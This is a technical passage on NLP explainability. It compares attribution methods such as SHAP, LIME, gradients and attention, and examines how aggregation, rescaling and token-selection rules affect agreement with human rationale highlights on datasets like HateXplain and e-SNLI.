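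Whether SHAP explains the probability or the log-odds can change which word ranks first. One review in SHAP's sentiment example opens with "Worth the entertainment value of a rental" and later includes "but there is nothing that really blows you away". "Worth" has a larger effect than "but" on the probability (0.164 against −0.114), but a smaller one on the log-odds (1.247 against −1.739). The example recommends log-odds on the grounds that probabilities are not additive. However, local accuracy makes SHAP values add up on either scale, so additivity alone doesn't determine which to use. According to its documentation, SHAP's wrapper for ready-made classifiers does not convert to log-odds by default. The code of ferret, a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, also runs SHAP on probabilities.

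With more than two classes, a token's score also depends on which class is explained and which classes it is compared with. Suppose a classifier uses HateXplain's three labels, and a slur changes the probability of hate speech from 0.30 to 0.60, offensive from 0.60 to 0.35, and normal from 0.10 to 0.05. The slur's effect on the hate speech class is +0.30. If the researcher first merges hate speech and offensive into a single "toxic" class, the effect on that class is only +0.05, because 0.25 of the increase in hate speech came from the offensive class.

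The researcher must also choose whether to explain the class the model predicted or the class that people consider correct. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, explained the correct class when they compared attributions with human highlights. The attributions and highlights then concern the same label, since the annotators were also justifying the correct one. But when the model misclassifies a text, the attributions describe the evidence for a label the model did not predict. Explaining the predicted class would show what led to the mistake, but the highlights would be evidence for a different label.

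### Other attribution methods

LIME, like Kernel SHAP, hides random words and fits a linear model to the outputs, using the coefficients as attributions. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text, and it usually adds a penalty that keeps the linear model simple. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's weights and penalty, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values, so the scores may not add up to the output. For example, if the full phrase "not good" has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.25, a linear fit without a penalty gives "not" +0.57 and "good" +0.07 for the negative class.

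Occlusion hides one token at a time and measures how much the model's output falls. It needs only one evaluation per token, plus one for the full text. Atanasova and colleagues replaced each hidden token with a baseline value of zero, which they describe as standard. For "not good", hiding "not" lowers the probability of the negative class from 0.9 to 0.1, and hiding "good" lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6.

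| Method | "not", negative class | "good", negative class |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| LIME, with the weights above | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| Occlusion | +0.80 | +0.30 |

Only SHAP gives "good" a negative score. Occlusion hides "not" only to score "not" itself, and LIME gives less weight to texts far from the original. All three calculations are correct for the same classifier, but they measure different things. Occlusion can also give words too little credit when they repeat each other. If a review calls the acting both "wonderful" and "superb", hiding either word may barely change the output, so both would score close to zero. SHAP would credit both, because each raises the output when the other is hidden.

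Gradient times input looks inside the model. A neural network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the products gives a score for the token:

$$\phi_i = \sum_d x_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,d}}$$

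Here $x_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. The score estimates the token's contribution relative to an embedding of zeros, and one forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for the whole text. Atanasova and colleagues combined the products in two ways. They averaged them, which ranks the tokens of a text exactly as the sum does, and they also took their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The L2 norm cannot be negative, so it shows how strongly a token affects the output but not in which direction.

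Integrated Gradients deals with a weakness of single gradients. When a model is already almost certain, a small change to any word may have hardly any effect, and the gradient is close to zero even for the decisive word. The method therefore moves in small steps from a baseline $x'$, such as embeddings of zeros or mask tokens, to the actual text $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = \sum_d (x_{i,d} - x'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

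Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen or more steps. The choice of baseline affects the scores much as the choice of replacement does in SHAP. The points between the baseline and the text do not correspond to any words.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 0.4 and 0.2. A token's score is the sum of the relevance across its embedding. Different kinds of layers need different rules for dividing relevance, so the method requires more adaptation to each type of model. Lundberg and Lee describe layer-wise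 relevance propagation as a special case of DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between the output for the text and the output for a reference input. They also combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values to make Deep SHAP, a faster way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks.

Attention weights require no separate explanation method, because transformer models already compute them. In each layer, the model updates a token's list of numbers by taking a weighted average over the tokens in the text, with positive weights that add up to 1. A common approach is to score each token by its weight when the last layer updates the token on which the classifier bases its decision. But a model can have more than a hundred sets of attention weights, and the researcher has to select or average them. Because the weights are all positive and are the same for every class, they also cannot separate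 evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative". By the last layer, the numbers at the position of "wonderful" also contain information from the words around it.

### What closed models rule out

SHAP, LIME and occlusion need only the model's outputs for altered texts. The gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation need access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and attention-based scores need its attention weights. A company that offers its model only through an online interface normally gives no access to these internals, so only the methods that alter the text can be used.

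SHAP and similar methods need a number to explain. A language model used as a classifier assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so a researcher can ask it for a label and explain the log-probability of the word "positive". Mindful Modeler reported that GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities, and that GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. Without log-probabilities, the researcher can score an answer as 1 if it is still "positive" and 0 if it is not, but this misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. If hiding "acting" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.85, the score would still be 1 and the measured effect would be zero. Shapley values could still give "acting" some credit, but only from combinations of tokens in which adding it changes the answer.

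For an interface that accepts and returns only text, SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* approximates the log-odds with a second model that measures text similarity, so the attributions depend partly on that model. Researchers can also run each altered text repeatedly and count how often each label comes back, but this multiplies an already large number of model calls. Mindful Modeler puts the minimum for Shapley values at a couple of hundred calls per text. At 200 calls each, the 20,148 posts in HateXplain would take about 4 million calls before any repetition.

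## Making attribution scores comparable with highlights

An annotator's highlight marks each word as selected or not. An attribution method can output several hundred numbers for each piece of a word, some of them negative, along with scores for special tokens the annotator never saw. Researchers have to convert this output to one score per word before they can measure its overlap with the highlight, and the conversions they choose can change the result.

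### From several hundred numbers to one

SHAP, LIME and occlusion hide whole tokens, so they produce one score per token. Gradient methods produce one score for each number in a token's embedding, and these have to be combined. Adding or averaging them lets positive and negative scores cancel, while taking the L2 norm does not. Suppose embeddings have four numbers, and gradient times input gives one token 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.4 and another token 0.1 four times. The first token has a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 0.81, and the second has a sum of 0.4 and a norm of 0.2, so the sum and the norm rank the two tokens in opposite orders.

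The table compares the mean and the L2 norm by the mean average precision that Atanasova and colleagues found for a transformer on e-SNLI, using human highlights as the reference. Average precision is high when the highlighted words rank near the top, and 1 is a perfect score. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes back only non-negative gradients.

| Method | Mean | L2 norm | Mean, untrained model |
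|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.356 | 0.624 | 0.280 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.340 | 0.615 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradient | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.255 |

Random scores got 0.297, so gradient times input and guided backpropagation did only slightly better than chance with averaging. In some other settings, the mean did worse than chance. For a convolutional network on e-SNLI, guided backpropagation scored 0.600 with the L2 norm but 0.269 with the mean, below the 0.299 of an untrained network.

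Averaging probably does damage because positive and negative values cancel out. Atanasova and colleagues conjecture instead that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between them, but the mean ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. Cancellation would also fit the result for plain gradients, where the choice of how to combine values made almost no difference, since software for that method commonly takes absolute values before averaging.

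The L2 norm also did better than the mean on a test that involves no highlights, which matters because better agreement with people would not be enough to recommend it. Atanasova and colleagues masked a growing share of the tokens, highest scores first, and measured the area under the curve of the model's performance, where a smaller area is better. For gradient times input on the same transformer, the area was 37.1 with the L2 norm and 57.0 with the mean. Random scores gave an area of 56.1.

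### Merging word pieces

Many models split less common words into pieces, and each piece gets its own attribution score. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) uses SHAP to explain a model that rates how relevant a document is to a question. In the question "Who directed Titanic?", the piece "Titan" got a score of −0.459. A person would highlight all of "Titanic" or none of it, so this score needs to be combined with the score for the rest of the word.

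Suppose a tokenizer splits "wonderful" in the example review into "wonder", with a SHAP value of 0.30, and "ful", with 0.15. The sum is 0.45, the mean is 0.225 and the maximum is 0.30. Only the sum keeps the total for the review at 0.44. The mean lowers the scores of words with many pieces, so a rare word with a total of 0.45 over five pieces would average 0.09 and rank below "but". The maximum leaves out any piece that counts against the label when another piece supports it, so a word with pieces at +0.10 and −0.30 would count as weak support for the label.

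The sum is therefore the natural choice for SHAP, though it suits some other methods less well. Attention weights and L2 norms are never negative, so small noise adds up. A word split into five pieces that score 0.03 each gets 0.15, whether or not the word matters. Even for SHAP, the sum can differ from the value the word would get if SHAP always hid the word's pieces together. Hiding whole words avoids this difference and matches what annotators see.

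The alternative is to leave the scores alone and split the highlight. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the toolkit, treats every piece of a highlighted word as highlighted, so words with more pieces have more influence on the overlap score. Before the split, average precision for the example review against the majority mask ("acting" and "wonderful") is 0.83. If the total of 0.45 for "wonderful" is made up of 0.30 for "wonder" and 0.15 for "ful", average precision rises to 0.92, because the ranking now begins with two correct tokens. If the same total is made up of 0.42 and 0.03, it falls to 0.81.

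### Leaving out what annotators could not highlight

Transformer classifiers usually add a marker at the start of a text and another at the end. Annotators never see these markers, so any attribution the markers receive counts as an error. If the start marker outranked "wonderful" in the example review, average precision would drop from 0.83 to 0.50.

How much attribution the markers receive depends on the method. Attanasio and colleagues print several methods' scores for a classifier's positive prediction on "Great movie for a great nap!" ferret hides the markers by default, but it rescales the scores so that the absolute values for all tokens, including the markers, sum to 1. The scores in the table sum to 0.98 for SHAP, 0.66 for LIME and 0.50 for gradient times input. Apart from rounding, the rest must belong to the markers, so half of the attribution from gradient times input went to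 symbols that are not part of the sentence. SHAP gave them almost nothing, and in another example, from ferret's *Explaining*, its scores for both markers were practically zero.

SHAP does not always give markers so little attribution. Yalavarthi applied it to a model that receives a question and a document with a separator between them. Across nine examples, the separator tokens consistently had positive SHAP values when the model rated the document relevant or was unsure. Yalavarthi suggests that the model may have learned the format of its training data, but adds that the pattern is a common artefact.

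Punctuation is less clear-cut, because annotators can highlight it but often have no reason to care whether they do. In ferret's example "I love your style!", SHAP gives the exclamation mark 0.061 and "I" only 0.014. An annotator who drags the cursor across "love your style" might or might not include the exclamation mark. Excluding punctuation from both the ranking and the mask keeps this arbitrary choice from affecting the result, but also ignores any real effect punctuation has on the model.

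For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis, so it would be fairer to leave the entire premise out of the ranking as well.

Prompts make attribution scores hardest to compare with highlights, because a language model used as a classifier takes an instruction as input along with the text, and the instruction can receive much of the attribution. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to four such models, used to judge the sentiment of film reviews and find signs of forced labour in news articles. The most relevant tokens were typically in the instruction, for example in the question or in the definition of a class, and agreement with human highlights was around zero in most settings. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the model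 preferred one label over another, had no substantial effect on agreement.

Removing the instruction's tokens from the ranking keeps them from taking places that highlighted words could occupy. The remaining words may still have small and noisy scores, because relevance propagation has already divided the output among all the tokens in the prompt. SHAP offers a cleaner solution if the researcher keeps the instruction visible and hides only words of the text. The base value is then the model's output for the instruction with an empty text, and the text's words share the entire difference between that output and the output for the full prompt.

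### Positive and negative scores

Highlights have no sign, but SHAP values do. Researchers can keep the signs, clip negative scores to zero or take absolute values.

Keeping the signs of attribution scores ranks words from the strongest support for the label to the strongest opposition. Clipping negative scores to zero keeps the order of the supporting words but ties opposing words with irrelevant ones. Taking absolute values ranks words by how much they moved the output in either direction. For the example review, average precision against the majority mask is 0.83 with signs kept or negatives clipped. It falls to 0.75 with absolute values, because "thin" rises from last place to second and pushes "acting" down to fourth.

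Most projects ask annotators to mark words that support the label, so keeping the signs or clipping negative scores to zero usually suits their highlights better than taking absolute values. Talukdar and colleagues clip both SHAP values and integrated gradients. Keeping signs and clipping can give different results only when the mask includes a word with a negative or zero score, such as "good" in "not good". Absolute values would suit a project that asked annotators to mark every word that counts for or against the decision.

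Absolute values can also hide a conflict between methods. In "Great movie for a great nap!", SHAP gives the second "great" a score of +0.35 for the positive class, and LIME gives it −0.24. Ranked by absolute value, it comes first under both methods, even though they differ on whether it raised or lowered the model's confidence in that class.

Attention weights and L2 norms have no signs, so comparing them with signed SHAP values mixes the difference between methods with the difference in how signs are treated. On e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues report 0.511 for a sampling version of Shapley values and 0.624 for gradient times input with the L2 norm. If they kept the signs of the Shapley values, part of the gap may come from highlighted words that lowered the output, which a signed ranking puts near the bottom but an L2 norm can put near the top. Scoring the absolute Shapley values as well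 would show how large that part is.

### Rescaling

Attributions from different methods, or for different texts, can vary greatly in size. Let $a_i$ be the score of token $i$. Min-max scaling maps the lowest score in a text to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i - \min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j}$$

Division by the maximum sets the highest score to 1 and leaves zero where it is:

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{\max_j a_j}$$

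Division by the sum turns each score into a share of the total, usually with absolute values in the denominator so that positive and negative scores do not cancel:

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

For the example review, they give:

| Token | SHAP value | Min-max | Divided by maximum | Divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| plot | −0.02 | 0.28 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
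| is | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| thin | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| acting | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| wonderful | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The tokens rank in the same order in every column because each formula divides all the scores in a text by the same positive number. Min-max scaling first subtracts the same number from every score, which also preserves the order. Average precision for the review is therefore 0.83 in every column, and any other measure that depends only on the ranking within a text is also unchanged. The order can change when no word supports the label. For example, dividing −0.1 and −0.4 by their maximum, −0.1, gives 1 and 4, which reverses the order.

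Neither of the overlap measures that Talukdar and colleagues use depends on the scale of the attribution scores, though they mention scale as a difference between SHAP and integrated gradients that matters for their fairness analysis. Rescaling leaves the ranking of tokens within a post unchanged and moves the median cut-off along with the scores. So where SHAP and integrated gradients give different results, they must order the tokens differently.

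Fixed cut-offs depend on the scale of the scores. A cut-off of 0.3 selects only "wonderful" from the raw SHAP values, but seven of the nine words after min-max scaling, including both instances of "the". Each "the" had an attribution of zero, which scaling raised to 0.31 because "thin" had a negative score. A more negative word would have raised it further. Clipping negative scores to zero before scaling prevents this, because the lowest score is then zero and scaling leaves it at zero. Clipping after scaling has no effect, because min-max scaling leaves no negative scores.

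Rescaling also matters when researchers pool the tokens of many texts into one ranking. In a second invented review, "The film is fine", "fine" has a SHAP value of 0.05, the other words have zero, and annotators highlighted only "fine". In a pooled ranking of raw values, "fine" comes fourth, below "but" from the first review, and average precision is 0.81. Dividing each review's scores by their maximum before pooling ties "fine" with "wonderful" at the top and raises average precision to 0.92. This rescaling hides how little the words in the second review affected the model's output, because it gives the strongest word in every text the same score. The annotators highlighted "fine" without comparing it to words in other reviews, which is a good reason to evaluate each text separately and average the results.

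### Toolkit defaults

Several of these choices are set by default in software. The default rescaling in ferret keeps the signs of the scores but includes the start and end markers in the sum. If the markers receive half of the attribution, every word's share is half of what it would be without them. This doesn't change the ranking of words within a text, but it would distort a comparison between methods at a fixed cut-off.

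When ferret adds a human mask to an explanation, it also adds a 0 for each marker by default. Its code for the overlap measures has options to drop the first and last tokens and to set negative scores to zero. Studies that use ferret should report both settings. For measures that need a set of words rather than a ranking, ferret selects the highest-scoring tokens with a positive influence, so words with negative scores never count as highlighted.

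*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer toolkit of the same name, built partly on ferret, that also selects only tokens with a positive influence for those measures. For the area under the precision-recall curve, which scores a ranking, the toolkit's *Evaluation Metrics* describes comparing the scores with the mask and mentions no rescaling. Rescaling is unnecessary because the toolkit calculates the curve for each text separately.

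EvalxNLP does apply min-max scaling in one of its faithfulness tests, a softer version of comprehensiveness that disturbs tokens at random instead of deleting a fixed set. The rescaled scores determine the probabilities, with the aim of disturbing important tokens most, so their size matters as well as their order. If the user supplies signed SHAP values for the example review, "the" gets a rescaled score of 0.31, nearly a third of the score for "wonderful", although its attribution is zero.

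## Choosing which tokens count as highlighted

Researchers need a rule for how many of SHAP's top-ranked words to select if they want to compare its ranking with a human rationale as two sets of words. The choice of rule affects measures such as token F1, which is high when most words in each set are also in the other.

The table shows the results of applying several rules to the example review. Each selection is scored against the majority mask ("acting" and "wonderful"). Negative SHAP values count as zero in every row except the one for signed scores.

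| Rule | Words selected | Number | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 after division by the maximum | wonderful | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top 2 | wonderful, but | 2 | 0.50 |
| Top 3 | wonderful, but, acting | 3 | 0.80 |
| Above the text's mean | wonderful, but, acting | 3 | 0.80 |
| At or above the text's median | wonderful, but, acting, is, is | 5 | 0.57 |
| At least 0.3 after min-max scaling of signed scores | all except "plot" and "thin" | 7 | 0.44 |
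| Whole text | all | 9 | 0.36 |

The SHAP values are the same throughout, yet F1 ranges from 0.36 to 0.80. Selecting two words gives a lower F1 than selecting one or three, because the second-ranked word, "but", is not in the human rationale and the third, "acting", is.

### Fixed cut-offs

A fixed cut-off selects every token whose score reaches a set value, so texts with more evidence can have longer rationales. But using one assumes that a given score means the same thing in every text.

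A fixed cut-off for attribution scores is doubtful because the scores can depend on text length. SHAP values for a probability sum to the difference between the output and the base value, which cannot exceed 1, so the tokens of a longer text usually have smaller scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens make this objection in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), and one of their examples is a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues that counted tokens with attributions above 0.1.

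Rescaling doesn't remove the problem. If the scores in a text sum to 1, the average score is 0.043 in a HateXplain post of 23 tokens and 0.0013 in a film review of 774. A cut-off of 0.01 could select most of the post and very little of the review. Dividing by the maximum score avoids this dependence on length, but whether a word is selected then depends on the highest score in the text. In the example review, "but" scores 0.22 after division, so a cut-off of 0.2 selects it. If "wonderful" had a SHAP value of 0.55 instead of 0.45, "but" would score 0.18 and would not be selected, even though its own attribution had not changed.

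Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared selecting tokens by a score cut-off with selecting a fixed number of top-scoring tokens. They rescaled the scores to sum to 1, then tried cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.5 and the top 3 to 25 tokens (at most 10 for LIME). Their datasets were HateXplain and BullySent, a set of social media posts that mix Hindi and English. They counted a token as human-highlighted if at least one annotator had highlighted it.

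| Method | HateXplain, top k | HateXplain, cut-off | BullySent, top k | BullySent, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Attention | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

These figures are IoU scores. On HateXplain, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input tie with the top k, but Integrated Gradients is well ahead with a cut-off. On BullySent, LIME scores almost twice as high as any other method with the top k but falls slightly behind two of them with a cut-off. Each method guided the training of the classifier it explained, so differences between rows partly reflect different classifiers. Comparisons within a row are unaffected because only the rule changes. Qureshi and colleagues give one figure per rule and do not state which k or cut-off produced each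 one.

### The dataset's average human length

DeYoung and colleagues proposed selecting the top $k_d$ tokens, where $k_d$ is the average length of a human rationale in dataset $d$. They introduced this rule for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to measure how the prediction changes when one removes as many tokens as people typically highlight. To compare attribution scores with human highlights, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off.

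Later work also applied the rule to overlap metrics. Attanasio and colleagues used it for token F1 and IoU in ferret. Mihaila used it for SHAP and other existing methods, with k set to 3 for SST-2, 9 for HateXplain and 15 for CoLA. Mihaila computed these averages on the training texts, so the test highlights did not influence the number of tokens selected.

Using the same k for every text doesn't account for differences in how much evidence each text contains. In e-SNLI, people highlighted a much larger share of the tokens in entailment pairs than in neutral pairs, so a single k will tend to be too small for entailment pairs and too large for neutral ones. A large k also makes it hard to distinguish between methods on short texts. If the top 15 tokens count as highlighted, then every token in a sentence of 15 tokens or fewer is highlighted, regardless of its score.

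The average also depends on the instructions given to annotators. For a 774-token Movie Reviews text, k would be about 58 with the original highlights and 148 with the exhaustive ones.

When researchers have no human highlights to average, they often choose the number of tokens arbitrarily. Kamp and colleagues found earlier studies that used 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 tokens, and one that used 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Another option is to use a percentage of each text's length, but this assumes that evidence grows in proportion to length, and a long review may have only one decisive sentence.

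### The length of the text's own rationale

Researchers can instead set k for each text to the number of tokens that people highlighted in it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports an F1 score computed this way. Because the number of selected tokens then equals the number of highlighted tokens, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of highlighted tokens that are in the top k.

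This rule passes information from the human rationale to the explanation. The SHAP scores do not show that two words of the example review are enough, and someone explaining a new text would have no human highlights to count. The rule helps most when a text has no highlights, because it then selects nothing and matches the annotators perfectly, even if the method gave large scores to irrelevant words.

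In the example, the selection closely follows the reference. Against annotator A's highlight, k is 1, the selection is "wonderful", and F1 is 1.00. Against C's, k is 3 and F1 is again 1.00. The union mask contains exactly the four words with the highest SHAP values, so F1 is 1.00 there too. The selection differs from the reference only for B's highlight (F1 of 0.67) and the majority mask (0.50).

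The rule gives every attribution method the same advantage, so it can still be used to compare methods. It is less suitable for comparing a method with a human annotator, who did not know how many words the others had marked. Using the right length also does not guarantee the highest score. In the example, the top 3 words score higher than the top 2, although the majority mask has two words.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) trains a regression model to predict what percentage of words to select, so that it doesn't have to look at each test highlight to decide. It uses the same procedure for every attribution method it compares. This is closer to how someone would use explanations on new texts, but it requires human highlights for training, and any error in the predicted percentage lowers the overlap score.

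### The mean and the median

The text's own mean or median gives a cut-off that adapts to the scale and length of the text. Neither rule needs human highlights.

Using the mean as the threshold tends to select few tokens when a handful have much larger scores than the rest. The mean of the example review's clipped scores is 0.073, so "but", "acting" and "wonderful" all exceed it. The mean is also sensitive to the largest score. If "wonderful" scored 0.95, the mean would rise to 0.129 and the other two words would fall below it.

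The median barely responds to extreme scores, but it fixes the number of selected tokens at about half the text, or more. That suits human highlights poorly, since people highlight well under half the tokens in all the main datasets. Talukdar and colleagues use a median rule to compute IoU on HateXplain. With $s_{it}$ as the clipped and rescaled score of token $t$ in post $i$, their published rule is

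$$\hat r_{it} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_{it} \ge \operatorname{median}(s_i), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Two limits on the results follow from this formula. Suppose a post has $n$ tokens, of which people highlighted $h$, so that the rationale density is $d = h/n$. At least half of any list of numbers is at or above its median, so the rule selects $m \ge n/2$ tokens. The overlap cannot contain more than $h$ tokens, and the union cannot contain fewer than $m$. Therefore

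$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{h}{m} \le \frac{h}{n/2} = 2d$$

When the density is below one half, the median rule cannot produce an IoU of 1, even with a perfect ranking. In the example review, it selects five words, including both highlighted ones, so IoU is 2/5 = 0.40. This is the highest IoU possible for this mask under the rule, even though SHAP ranked "but" above "acting".

Since the limit holds for every post, it also holds for averages. Talukdar and colleagues report an average density of 0.194, which would limit average IoU to 0.39. Their average IoU per post ranges from 0.23 to 0.34 across classifiers and attribution methods, so the best result would be close to the limit. However, they do not state whether the average density includes posts without highlights. If the average counts those posts as zero, the density among posts with highlights is about 0.35 and the limit is about 0.71, so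 the best result would be well below it.

The other limit is that the rule selects the whole post when more than half of its clipped scores are zero, because the median is then zero and every score is at or above it. In that case, IoU equals the density, regardless of which words received positive scores.

The example review comes close to this, with four of its nine clipped scores at zero. If the first "is" had a SHAP value of −0.01 instead of 0.01, there would be five zeros, and the rule would select all nine words. This change of 0.02 in the SHAP value of an unimportant word would lower F1 from 0.57 to 0.36 and IoU from 0.40 to 0.22.

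In the work of Talukdar and colleagues, this problem should affect SHAP more than Integrated Gradients. They scored each token by the L2 norm of its Integrated Gradients values, which is never negative, so clipping changes nothing and exact zeros should be rare. SHAP values are often negative, and clipping sets those to zero. SHAP had lower IoU than Integrated Gradients for every classifier, but it also had lower AUPRC, which does not depend on the cut-off, so the median rule cannot explain the whole difference.

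Changing "at or above" the median to "above" would prevent the rule from selecting a whole post, because at most half the tokens can be above the median. In the example, the rule would then select four words, and F1 would rise to 0.67. Half the tokens is still more than most annotators highlight. Talukdar and colleagues use AUPRC as their main measure and acknowledge that sparse highlights make IoU more sensitive to the cut-off.

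### Dynamic k

The 2023 paper by Kamp and colleagues proposes letting the pattern of scores determine how many tokens to select. It treats the scores in text order as a sequence, called the attribution profile, and looks for peaks:

1. Compute the attribution of every token and keep the tokens in their original order.
2. Compute the mean attribution of the text.
3. Find every token whose score is higher than those of both its immediate neighbours.
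4. Keep the tokens from step 3 whose scores are also above the mean.
5. Count the remaining tokens. Their number is k, and they form the selection.

In the example review, the first "is" is a local peak because its score of 0.01 is higher than its neighbours' scores of −0.02 and −0.20, but step 4 removes it because it is below the mean of 0.049. "But" and "acting" pass both conditions. "Wonderful" has the highest score but no neighbour on its right, a case the published definition does not cover. If the end of the text counts as a lower neighbour, the selection is "but", "acting" and "wonderful", with an F1 of 0.80. If the last word cannot be a peak, the selection loses "wonderful" and F1 falls to 0.50. Keeping the end marker in the sequence during the peak search would give "wonderful" a right-hand neighbour.

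Peak detection avoids selecting several high scores from the same part of a sentence, but people often highlight whole phrases. Two adjacent tokens cannot both be peaks, because each would have to score higher than the other. In a highlighted six-token phrase, dynamic k can select at most three tokens, which limits F1 to 0.67 even when it selects nothing else. This limit matters little in e-SNLI, where the average highlighted passage in the validation data is 1.6 tokens long, but more in Movie Reviews, where it is 6.6. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated tokens may not reflect how people group words into phrases.

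Tied scores cause a related problem. If SHAP's Partition explainer gives "not" and "good" equal scores, the published rule selects neither, because neither score is strictly higher than the other.

Kamp and colleagues tested dynamic k on e-SNLI, using six attribution methods to explain one classifier. Annotators had highlighted 4 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Dynamic k selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. It mainly helped gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which agreed poorly with the other methods. For gradient times input, agreement with other methods was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. For Integrated Gradients, the gain over a fixed k of 4 was 0.01. Neither method improved on a fixed k above 5. Dynamic k is therefore most useful when researchers have no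 human highlights to help them choose a fixed k.

### Testing the threshold for a peak

Agreement usually rises as methods select more tokens, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The extra tokens selected for Integrated Gradients could therefore explain its small gain. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for a better threshold in step 4. They tried the mean, the median, and the mean plus or minus one or two standard deviations, each computed both from all scores and from positive scores only.

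They wanted k to be close to the length of human highlights, 4±3 tokens, and the methods to agree more than they would by chance. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied the same peak rule, and compared the selected tokens with the original selection. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores but removes their connection to particular words. If a method agrees better with its own shuffled scores than with other methods, the threshold is probably letting in too many tokens.

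They ran the shuffled-score test on the three thresholds that came closest to the human rationales in length. The table gives the lowest and highest average k among the six attribution methods.

| Threshold | Average k | Methods with some agreement below the shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 4.5 to 7.3 | 2 of 6 |
| Mean of positive scores | 3.3 to 4.6 | none |
| Median of positive scores | 4.5 to 6.2 | 3 of 6 |

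Their agreement measure is the average share of methods that selected a token, taken over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, it equals (1 + IoU)/2, so it is 0.5 when they have no token in common. When the threshold was the mean of all scores, as in the original setup, Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with a shuffled copy of its own scores (0.60, or an IoU of 0.20) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59, or an IoU of 0.16 to 0.18).

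Kamp and colleagues recommend using the mean of the positive scores as the threshold, which is higher because it leaves out negative scores. The evidence for it is modest. For four of the six methods, the lowest agreement with another method equals the shuffled result to two decimal places. The number of tokens selected also varies less than the number people highlight, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.7 compared with 3. A threshold can match the average human length without selecting more tokens in the texts where people highlighted more.

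The test also measures agreement between attribution methods, so passing it does not mean that people would highlight the selected words. In the example review, the five positive scores average 0.132. Using this average as the threshold leaves only "wonderful" and lowers F1 against the majority mask from 0.80 to 0.67. The higher threshold removes "but", which the majority did not highlight, and "acting", which they did.

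### What to report

Since no rule suits every dataset, studies should report overlap over a range of k. For the example review, the results are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At k = 3, the selection contains both highlighted words, and each further word only lowers precision. The table shows this, but an F1 of 0.50 on its own could mean either that the method missed a highlighted word (k = 2) or that the rule selected too many words (k = 6).

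Averaging over the range is more compact but hides this difference. Brinner and Zarrieß average F1 over 19 selections, from the top 5% to the top 95% of tokens. On Movie Reviews, the average is 0.390 for Shapley values and 0.404 for MaRC, a method that searches for a mask preserving the information needed for the prediction. When k is instead set to the number of tokens humans highlighted in each text, Shapley values score 0.426 and MaRC scores 0.423. The second difference is too small to favour either method, but MaRC's lead in the first comparison depended on the rule for selecting tokens.

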